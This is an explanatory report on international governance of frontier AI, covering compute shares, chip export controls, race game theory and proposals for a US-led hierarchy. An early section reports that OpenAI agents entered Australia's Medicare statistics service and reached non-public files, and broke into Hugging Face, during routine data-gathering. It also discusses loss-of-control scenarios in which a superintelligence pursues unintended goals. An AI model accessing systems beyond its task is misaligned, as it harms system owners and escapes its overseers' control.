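# International governance of frontier AI: hierarchy, differentiated obligations and balance of power

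## Why frontier AI is a problem between states

International governance of frontier AI is the attempt by states to jointly control the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and their development. The same general-purpose system can write software, answer medical questions and look for security holes in other people's computers. Scholars, companies and governments have proposed four broad ways to do this: one leading power sets the rules, rivals restrain each other with threats, governments sign a treaty with limits, or they build the technology jointly.

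Frontier AI depends on compute, which means both the chips and data centres that train and run AI and the amount of calculation they perform. Calculation is measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. The size of a training run, the long calculation that produces a model from data, is its total number of FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A hundred thousand such chips, with no loss of efficiency, would take less than twelve days. Few states can assemble that many chips, and those that do need buildings, electricity and a supplier, all of which outsiders may notice.

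Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily important tasks. People dispute whether it exists yet. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, remains hypothetical.

### Harm that crosses borders

A state can regulate the developers on its own territory, but this does not protect it from AI systems that others build and run elsewhere. *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that an agent of the American company OpenAI entered Australia's Medicare statistics service on 18 June 2026 during ordinary data-gathering and reached some non-public files. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Australia learned of the incident about three months later. In July,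 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The known harm to governments was slight. Australian authorities have found no evidence so far that patient records leaked, and Outlook India's *OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up At Govt Sites* notes that the disclosures about American government websites do not establish that sensitive systems were compromised.

The larger fears concern systems far more capable than these. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers of a race to build superintelligence. First, a rival may win. Second, the race may lead to war, because governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, and two of them may each believe they are stronger. Third, the winner may lose control of the system it has built. Training rewards a system for what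 it does but reveals little about why it does it, so developers may discover only after release that it pursues goals they did not intend. Loss of control would harm every state, including those that took no part in the race.

Of the dangers they discuss, Rendall and colleagues are most tentative about war. States have gone to war before to stop a rival from growing stronger. But leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine either attacking the other's data centres over an activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues still think an attack would be possible if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

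### Order without an authority above states

Political scientists call world politics anarchic because no authority above states makes and enforces laws for them. There can still be plenty of order. A treaty is a written agreement that binds its members under international law, but no police force enforces it, so the members have to monitor each other and punish violations themselves. A regime is broader and includes all the rules, expectations and procedures by which states govern an issue, with or without a treaty.

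Under a balance of power, no state can dominate the others, because they can match, block or punish it. In a hierarchy, some states accept, or have to accept, another state's authority over part of their conduct. Hierarchy differs from inequality, which concerns only what states possess. If one state has fifty times its neighbour's compute but the neighbour still makes its own rules for AI, the two are unequal but not in a hierarchy. If the neighbour lets the state with more compute license its data centres, because it wants chips or fears the consequences of refusing, the two are in a hierarchy on that subject, though perhaps not on any other.

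Superintelligence might widen the gap between states enough to give one of them a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state that gained such an advantage could turn anarchy into hierarchy, and that a superintelligence outside human control might end up at the top of the hierarchy.

### The race as a game

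Whether states can restrain each other under anarchy depends a good deal on what each expects to gain by cheating. Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing. The figures below are invented and show what the first state gets. The same values apply to its rival with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **First state restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **First state races** | 3 | 2 |

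Let p be the first state's estimate of the chance that its rival restrains. Restraint then has an expected value of 4p, and racing has an expected value of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3. A state that is 80% sure its rival will restrain expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it restrains. A state that is only 50% sure expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races.

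Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt, which is a kind of coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and in either one neither state gains by changing course alone. Both states prefer mutual restraint, and the obstacle to it is each state's doubt that the other will hold back.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected payoff from racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which exceeds the 4p from restraint at every possible value of p. A state therefore does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Both states race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance cannot solve it. The payoffs have to change, for instance through a penalty of 2 on whoever races alone, which would restore the first game.

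### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI first. The best-known reply, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), accepts the race advocates' premises for the sake of argument and tries to show that they lead to a different conclusion.

The argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. This would require capability to jump too quickly for others to keep up, and the new systems would have to undermine an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments know about this advantage, act rationally and put their survival first.

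If both hold, a rival must see the project as a threat to its existence and has reason to attack before it is completed, perhaps in a limited way that it hopes to contain. Secrecy does little to help, because a rival that cannot keep pace through espionage has more reason to use force. The rival might hold back if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be close, and the leader would lack the time for safety work that a large lead was supposed to provide.

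If an AI system could defeat every army, as the first premise holds, it would also be the most dangerous system to lose control of. The sudden jump in capability that would give it a decisive advantage would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling it. Whoever commands the system at home, whether a company, a project leader or a security service, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

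Once these dangers are counted, even a state that races alone does badly, so the game is a trust dilemma. The published illustration assigns a state 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone (the printed table swaps the values for racing alone and restraint alone, but the text requires this order). With those payoffs, a state should expect to do better by restraining itself if the chance that the other does the same exceeds one in nine. Verification, or checking that another party keeps an agreement, could therefore be far from perfect and still make restraint the better choice.

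The argument relies heavily on the figure of one in nine, but another example in the same paper shows how much that figure depends on its assumptions. In this example, the United States is 90% confident that it can control a superintelligence. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States abstains, which it considers as bad as extinction. Building carries a 10% risk of ruin and abstaining a 20% risk, so the United States builds. Washington would prefer restraint only if it were more than 90% sure that Beijing would abstain too. This example counts loss of control as the only danger of building and leaves out war and a coup at home. The low threshold therefore depends on those two dangers being real, and on leaders believing that they are.

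### What a sceptic answers

Advocates of racing argue that the table's value for racing alone is too low. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes one of them, Hunter Ash, who holds that "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button", and that nobody could enforce a treaty. If he is right, racing alone is worth more than 4.

The post, a 2026 piece by a philosophy teacher, responds with a calculation. If mutual restraint is worth 0, victory +1 and doom −9, a state that builds alone with a 10% chance of doom expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as under mutual restraint. Above 10%, building alone is worse than mutual restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The threshold is 1% if doom is 99 times as bad as victory is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size. The harm of losing the race does not affect the threshold, because a state deciding whether to cheat on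 a restrained rival is not about to lose.

That is correct, but it concerns only which game the states are in. Fear of losing raises how much trust they need. If restraint alone is worth −6 instead of 0 in the table above, the required confidence rises from 2/3 to 8/9. The game is still a trust dilemma, but hardly any pair of rivals would resolve it through goodwill.

Economists and mathematicians at RAND, an American research organisation, have written the dividing line down. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two equal countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. A country that stays at the baseline while the other accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for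 misuse, loss of control or war. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in a coordination game when c is the larger. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the left side is 1.6: a shared cost of 1 means a race, and a shared cost of 3 leaves room for an agreement. Mutual acceleration stays stable in both cases. Once the other country has accelerated, the cost falls due anyway and no longer counts as a reason to hold back.

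The longer version of their model, in which AGI may or may not arrive in any given round, gives the sceptic another argument. States benefit from AI before AGI arrives, and if the faster course also brings larger benefits in the meantime, restraint gets harder to sustain, whatever AGI eventually brings. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, first models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage. It finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

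All of these symmetrical games leave out the fact that one state is usually ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models such a lead. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from that catastrophe is expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe victory. In a winner-takes-all race between equals with little technical uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that a state does better to hold back against a rival that also holds back once the harm exceeds about 1.6. If one state instead has a lead that would win it 88 races in 100 at equal pace, it has no reason to race against a rival that holds back, whatever the level of harm, because it expects to win anyway. The laggard holds back only if it puts the harm above about 3.6. When the harm is between roughly 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner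 holds back whatever the laggard does and the laggard races, a situation the paper calls "Subversion".

The sceptic can argue more strongly from a state being behind than from the size of the prize, because the argument does not require a leader who is indifferent to extinction. Both states in the model consider a catastrophe equally bad, and within that range of severity, being behind is enough reason to race.

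The mathematics does not show how frightened real leaders are. Roussel and colleagues see concern rising, citing in part the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. But a government can sign a declaration without being very worried. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and report that his administration cites the fear of losing ground as a reason against regulation. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and warn that it may start if Americans keep insisting that it already has. In a trust dilemma, a false belief about the rival is enough to start the race. The trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe is plausible if the dangers they identify are real, but nobody has shown that both governments see the situation that way, and a regime that relied on this alone would be fragile.

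### A test case: the undeclared training run

A hypothetical case shows where the four models differ. A leading state holds 75% of the world's compute, a rival holds 15%, and all other states together hold 10% (real shares are harder to establish). The leading state suspects the rival of a large undeclared training run.

A rival with a fifth of the leading state's compute can still match its largest run. If the leader spreads its chips over many uses and gives a fifth of them to that run, the rival only has to put all of its own into one. Suspicion also does damage before anyone has confirmed it. With the values in the first table, a leading state whose confidence in the rival drops from 80% to 50% should stop restraining itself. The rival can work this out too, so even an innocent rival then has reason to start the run it is suspected of.

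Under hierarchy, the leading state demands that its rival stop the training run and open the site to inspection, but is not inspected itself. If the rival refuses, the leading state cuts off its access to chips and services. The rival will comply if it would lose more from being cut off than it would gain from the run. It may decide that it would not, because it already has 15% of the world's compute.

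In a balance of power, each state deters the other from a bid for dominance by threatening to wreck the attempt. The leading state signals that it can disable its rival's training run, by cyberattack or worse, while the rival keeps the means to do the same to the leading state's far larger data centres. If the leading state wrongly suspects its rival of making such a bid, it may attack a data centre that was training nothing of importance.

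With a treaty in force, the leading state can use an agreed procedure when it suspects its rival of a violation. The rival must account for its chips, admit inspectors, and stop any training run they find above the limit. The leading state is subject to the same limit and inspections, and has five times as much to inspect. If the inspectors find no violation, both states benefit, because the result can raise confidence back above two-thirds.

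If the states build frontier AI jointly, any large national run is a breach, whatever its purpose, because all such runs belong in the common facility. A rival that conducts one risks losing its seat there and its share of the results. This assumes the leading state has already placed much of its 75% under common control, and it is not obvious why it would.

The states with the remaining 10% can neither carry out the training run nor stop it. If a leading state sets the terms, it will expect them to join its embargo. If the two rivals threaten each other, the other states mostly have to accept the outcome. Their weakness helps them only in inspections, because an inspector from a country with no frontier programme has less to gain from a false finding than one from either rival.

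## Who controls the computing power, and how long that gives control

Developers make an AI model from data, computing power ("compute") and algorithms, the methods by which a computer turns data into a model. A government could try to ration any of the three, but most proposals for controlling AI focus on compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the usual reasons: outsiders can detect compute, whoever holds it can deny it to others, inspectors can count it, and only a few companies can supply it.

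A frontier training run takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in a data centre that is easy to see from above. Each chip is a physical object that can do only one job at a time, so whoever holds it can stop others from using it. Data and algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy them once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips also have known speeds, so an inspector with a list of a rival's chips can work out the largest training run the rival could finish in a month.

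A finished model is harder to control than the computing power used to train it, because running a copy takes far less compute than training and a thief can take the copy across a border. Sastry and colleagues concede that a state could hide a data centre underground or inside a factory, and that finding the building would not reveal what its chips are calculating. Some dangerous systems, such as specialised military ones, may need little compute even to train.

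### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon with light. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor is unlikely to appear soon.

American companies design most AI chips. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) credits Nvidia with roughly half of the AI chips installed worldwide and as much as two-thirds of the computing capacity. Google and Amazon design much of the rest. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

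The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it working. The main makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one component. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the leading packaging capacity, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

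Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### What the national shares measure

The most widely circulated figures put the United States' share of global AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses them to argue that middle powers should build frontier AI together. The American and Chinese figures come from Epoch AI, which measured only the performance of the chip clusters located in each country in May 2025.

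The blueprint also gives the quantities behind the shares, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The United States had 1,079,000, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries together 79,000. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. Growth between the two dates is not enough to explain the gap, so the shares describe only a sample of the world's computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026), which draws on the same organisation's data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

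Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gave a newer estimate in October 2026, which tracks chips through customs records and adds those that China makes for itself. It found that 72% of the AI compute built since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts by owner, using Epoch AI's ownership data, and puts China's share at about 11% when it measures chips by the electricity they draw, which gives more weight to inefficient chips. The 15% and 10% estimates count different things, so the difference between them does not show a Chinese decline.

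Abecassis and colleagues write that the United States "controls" its 75%, but control can mean several things. If an American company owns chips in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a developer in Singapore, Malaysia can inspect the building or switch off its power, the company can close the developer's account, and Washington can order the company to do so. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers use chips belonging to somebody else, as this one does. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that companies could also act for their own reasons, cutting weaker states off from compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

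### The power to cut others off

A state can deny chips to others without having many of its own. The Netherlands has a small part of the world's compute, yet no one can build a leading chip factory without machines from the Dutch company ASML. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call the use of such positions "weaponized interdependence". Global trade and finance run through networks in which a few hubs handle most of the traffic, and a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch others or to shut them out. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) applies the idea to American chip controls on China.

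The United States has authority over Nvidia because Nvidia is an American company. It also claims jurisdiction over foreign products made with American technology. Since October 2022 it has used both powers to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, describes how the rules drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will. The Biden administration also drew up a plan to sort all countries into tiers for chip exports, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

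An embargo stops new chips from arriving but leaves the installed ones running, so the embargoed state's share of the world's compute shrinks only as fast as the world's stock grows. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the last twelve months' sales make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold. A state with 10% of the world's compute that could neither buy nor make another chip would have 4% after a year and 1.6% after two. In the test case of the undeclared training run, the rival already has the chips it needs, so an embargo would not stop that run, but it would make the next generation of runs much harder.

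China has chokepoints too. By May 2025 it had responded to the chip controls by restricting critical minerals and rare earths, which carmakers and electronics companies in other countries need.

### Can China make its own?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. In total computing power, Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 H100 chips and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei's would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

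The export controls are partly responsible for Huawei's two main handicaps, in chip manufacturing and memory. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the best lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to fit about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area until at least 2030. The memory shortage is more urgent. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

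After that the forecast is much less certain. If Chinese memory production grows 18-fold by the end of 2030, which Epoch AI considers optimistic, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. This would be only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia makes now.

Percentages of Nvidia's output are a poor guide to whether China can train a dangerous model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. With no loss of efficiency, the Huawei centre could still finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. Real runs lose a good deal of efficiency to communication between chips and to immature software. Epoch AI reports that when the Chinese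 developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

DeepSeek still plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). That is half of the 320,000 Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The chip shortage probably limits how many experiments Chinese developers can do, and how many copies of a model they can run for customers or the state, more than it limits the size of their largest training run.

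### Chips and models that get through

Smugglers have supplied a large part of China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached the country illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute, so a count that omits these chips would be far too low. The range is wide because the evidence is indirect. Much of it comes from journalists' reports of diverted shipments and of chips on sale in China, and Epoch AI warns that some chips may be counted in both groups. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Tracking chips after their sale might reduce smuggling.

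A single US licensing decision could change the balance more than years of smuggling. In April 2025 Washington banned sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, which does arithmetic about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a sale of three million H200s, which would bring China more than three times the computing power of Huawei's entire output for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes a stalemate in the spring, with Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero, and the press reported first shipments only in July.

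Capability can also spread without any chips crossing a border. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, and so gains some of the stronger model's ability without repeating the work that produced it. Export controls on hardware do not cover this, and the owner of the stronger model has to detect it among millions of ordinary queries.

Open-weight models are even easier to obtain. Their developers publish the parameters, the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some open models nearly matched the best closed ones in certain capabilities after three months, though the same blueprint elsewhere puts the lag at more than six months. By either estimate, a lead in compute gave less than a year in which others could not obtain a given capability. Abecassis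 and colleagues expect the lag to grow, because security agencies in the leading states will press companies not to publish models that could serve as weapons. That seems right for the state in front, but a government that is behind has the opposite interest, since every strong model its companies publish leaves the leader with less to withhold.

Anyone who downloads a model still needs computing power to run it at scale. A laboratory with a few hundred chips and a government with a few million can use the same model, but only the government can run a vast number of copies at once for cyberattacks or weapons research.

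### How a fixed cap erodes

Some proposed treaties would limit the size of training runs. The difficulty is that better algorithms and cleaner data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a cap of C₀ has to fall to

C₀ / gᵗ

after t years to hold capability where it was. The table starts from a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and uses two assumed rates of progress.

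| Years after agreement | Cap if efficiency triples each year | Cap if efficiency rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

If the parties instead leave the cap at 10²⁵ FLOP, then after two years a legal training run produces a model that would at the start have taken 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the slower rate, or 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the faster one.

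Lowering the cap every year solves that problem but weakens detectability, more than it weakens the other three properties that make compute governable. A thousand H100s at full efficiency need 116 days for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but just over three days for one of 2.8 × 10²³. Inspectors who began by watching a few enormous data centres would also have to watch universities and medium-sized companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous, and a cheater would have a much smaller operation to hide.

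Nobody knows next year's rate of progress, and efficiency is hard to measure even in retrospect. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to more careful selection of its training data. But this comparison of parameter counts and a few benchmark scores measures neither training compute nor general ability, so a treaty body that lowered its cap 90-fold on such evidence would be guessing.

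These efficiency gains weaken compute caps more than they change the ranking of states. If everyone's efficiency triples, a state with five times its rival's compute still has five times as much, and it can use the compute it saves to train a more capable model. Control over chips can therefore preserve a lead for years but fail to keep a particular capability from others for more than two or three. That may be acceptable to a state that worries mainly about losing its lead, but it is much worse for anyone who fears that some capabilities are too dangerous for anybody to have.

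### The case against denying chips

The Cairo Review essay argues that the controls harm the United States, which imposes them. It says they have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars and led to the Chinese mineral restrictions. It also says they have increased the danger to Taiwan, because Beijing might move against the island if it believed that American companies were close to AGI on chips made there. The essay argues that worldwide safety rules can't work without China, and that China won't help write them while the United States is trying to hold it back. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the controls have "largely backfired", but he has a commercial interest because Nvidia is losing a market.

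There is good evidence that export controls speed up China's switch to domestic chips. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and every Chinese developer that has to work with its software helps to improve it. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that this growth starts from too low a base to matter soon. It estimates that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its computing power would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2% because of Nvidia's progress. The Council's estimate for 2026 is close to Epoch AI's. The controls may have both sped up the growth of China's chip industry and kept it far behind for the rest of the decade.

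The claim that the industry is harmed is weaker, since sales of AI computing power have more than doubled every year since 2024. The evidence on Taiwan is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States, which gives Beijing a strong reason not to disrupt Taiwan's chip factories. But a government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage might accept the loss.

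The objection about cooperation is harder to answer with production figures. A policy of keeping China behind gives Beijing little reason to believe that Washington prefers mutual restraint. The controls could help secure an agreement if the United States offered to relax them in return for limits and inspections. That offer will be worth less once China makes enough memory of its own. If Epoch AI's projections are roughly right, the offer would be very valuable to Beijing in 2027 but perhaps not by the early 2030s.

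## Hierarchy: one leading state sets the terms

If one state sets the rules for frontier AI, the others do not have to negotiate them. The leading state writes the safety standards and supplies chips and models only to countries that meet them. Writers in the United States and Britain have proposed several versions of this arrangement since 2024. All of them rely on the control over chip supply that the United States shares with a few allies.

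### Authority and strength

In *Regional hierarchy* (2009), the political scientist David Lake defines hierarchy as a relationship in which one actor has authority over another. The ruler has a right to give orders, the subordinate has a duty to carry them out if it can, and the ruler may punish it if it does not. This authority depends on subordinates accepting the ruler's right to rule, so a robber who makes people obey at gunpoint does not have it.

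Lake argues that one state can have authority over another. Many scholars have concluded that it cannot, because no law above states confers authority the way a country's law gives an elected governor the powers of the office. In Lake's account, authority may also grow out of an exchange. A dominant state provides order, which includes some safety from violence, secure property and a reasonable expectation that others will keep their agreements. In return, weaker states comply with the demands needed to maintain that order and come to regard them as rightful. If the dominant state stops providing order, they withdraw their acceptance.

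Lake measures hierarchy by the number of actions that the dominant state may regulate. A weaker state might, for instance, let the dominant state decide which alliances it may join but refuse to follow it into a war. With AI, a leading state might at first license only the largest data centres, and later also chip exports and military uses. Each addition would make the relationship more hierarchical. The extreme case is empire, in which the dominant state decides a broad range of its subordinates' economic and security policy.

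Hegemony usually means that one state is so strong that it shapes the conditions under which others act, whether or not they are obliged to obey it. In an alliance, states promise to help each other, and each decides for itself how to keep the promise. An alliance can contain a hierarchy if the weaker members let the strongest decide for them.

McConaughey, Musgrave and Nexon (2018), in *Beyond anarchy*, argue that only hierarchies of governance, not rankings by wealth or prestige, contradict the picture of states under anarchy. They also compare how much the centre's terms vary from member to member. Members with the same terms can object together when the centre breaks those terms, but members with separate bargains have less in common to defend, and the centre can play them off against each other.

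Lake's definition of hierarchy is narrower than the everyday one, which also covers states that obey only under threat. By one account, the Netherlands and Japan joined the American chip controls against their will, which would make their compliance an example of coercion rather than authority. A state that obeys out of fear will look for other suppliers, and the leader has to keep watching it.

### Four proposals

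In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, build more powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American AI developer that would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer the technology's other benefits to any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Countries that refused would face growing isolation and a much stronger military opponent. Amodei hopes that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually give up competing and accept the same offer. The best outcome he imagines is an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently keep the upper hand they had when the Cold War ended.

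*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, would require coalition members to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny both to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, defend each other, and renounce AI-powered repression at home. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, as in an alliance. But the coalition cannot work if a member remains free to sell lithography machines to China, so somebody must have authority over at least that decision.

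In *Chips for Peace*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) borrows from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The United States and its democratic allies would supply chips, cloud computing and other benefits, including cash and cheap access to models. In return, members would hold their own AI developers to common safety standards and help to keep high-risk systems away from non-members. The plan would rely on inspectors, reviews by other members and the intelligence services of the most powerful members to detect violations. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe also suggests procedures to stop the stronger members from acting alone, so his plan is less hierarchical than Amodei's, at least as written.

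Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes two relevant proposals. The first, a Secure Chips Agreement, would add a condition to existing export controls. An international agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI and check whether governments enforce them. The states that make advanced chips would refuse to sell large quantities to any country that failed the check, and could resume sales once it complied. Only about one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to fall under the agreement. Belfield would start with a register of these chips, based on reports from six companies, and then add random audits. Later chips might need a regularly renewed electronic certificate, without which they would slow down or stop.

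Belfield's second proposal is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would build frontier AI together. The data centres would be in the United States, protected by its security services. Allies would contribute money, chips, researchers and energy. Washington would consult them but make the final decisions and get the most access to the results. An unhappy ally could leave, and Belfield describes no punishment beyond losing what the project offers. He compares the project to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries get different levels of access depending on what they pay.

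Belfield ranks this allied project against a private one and a purely national one. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he says the field has no consensus on them.

### The argument, premise by premise

The proposals differ in how much they bind the leader, but the case for hierarchy needs five premises:

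1. One state, or a coalition that it leads, is well ahead in frontier AI.
2. The lead will last long enough to support a regime.
3. The leader can keep others from getting the chips and models they need.
4. It will use this power to make AI safer.
5. Other states gain more by following than by resisting.

If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all of them were true. But they are not independent. For instance, stricter exclusion may prolong the lead, but it also gives the excluded states more reason to resist.

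There is good evidence that the United States and its allies lead in AI hardware. O'Keefe credits the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe with more than 90% of the total value of the AI chip supply chain. Belfield finds that many steps in that chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while the nuclear-related goods that supplier states control have between 6 and 59 each. It is much less clear that this lead gives the United States power over other states in general. The American military had far better technology than the Taliban and still left Afghanistan, because governments fight most wars with only a fraction of their resources.

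Amodei expects AI to make a far bigger difference. He compares a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. The systems he has in mind do not exist yet, though he thinks they are coming soon. But the leader in a regime like Belfield's only has to withhold something that others want, not win wars, and the present lead in hardware may be enough for that.

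Belfield argues that countries cannot get around a chip embargo by stockpiling, because each generation of chips is soon out of date. He concedes that his proposals become much less attractive if algorithms improve greatly or if developers learn to spread a training run over many sites. Algorithms have improved so fast that control over chips can probably keep a given capability from others for only two or three years.

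Amodei accepts that the coalition's advantage may be temporary but hopes the coalition can make it durable. That might happen if the leader's AI sped up the development of its successors so much that nobody could catch up. But Katzke and Futerman warn that such a sudden jump in capability leaves the least time for safety work.

**Exclusion.** The United States cannot exclude anyone without help from the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, which control key parts of the supply chain. Belfield considers whether American allies could start their own project, with Dutch machines, East Asian chips, British and Canadian researchers and French electricity. He thinks it would lack credibility, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence against China. This fits Lake's theory well, since Washington provides military protection and its allies comply on chips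 in return, whatever they think about the dangers of AI. Doubts about American protection would therefore weaken the chip controls.

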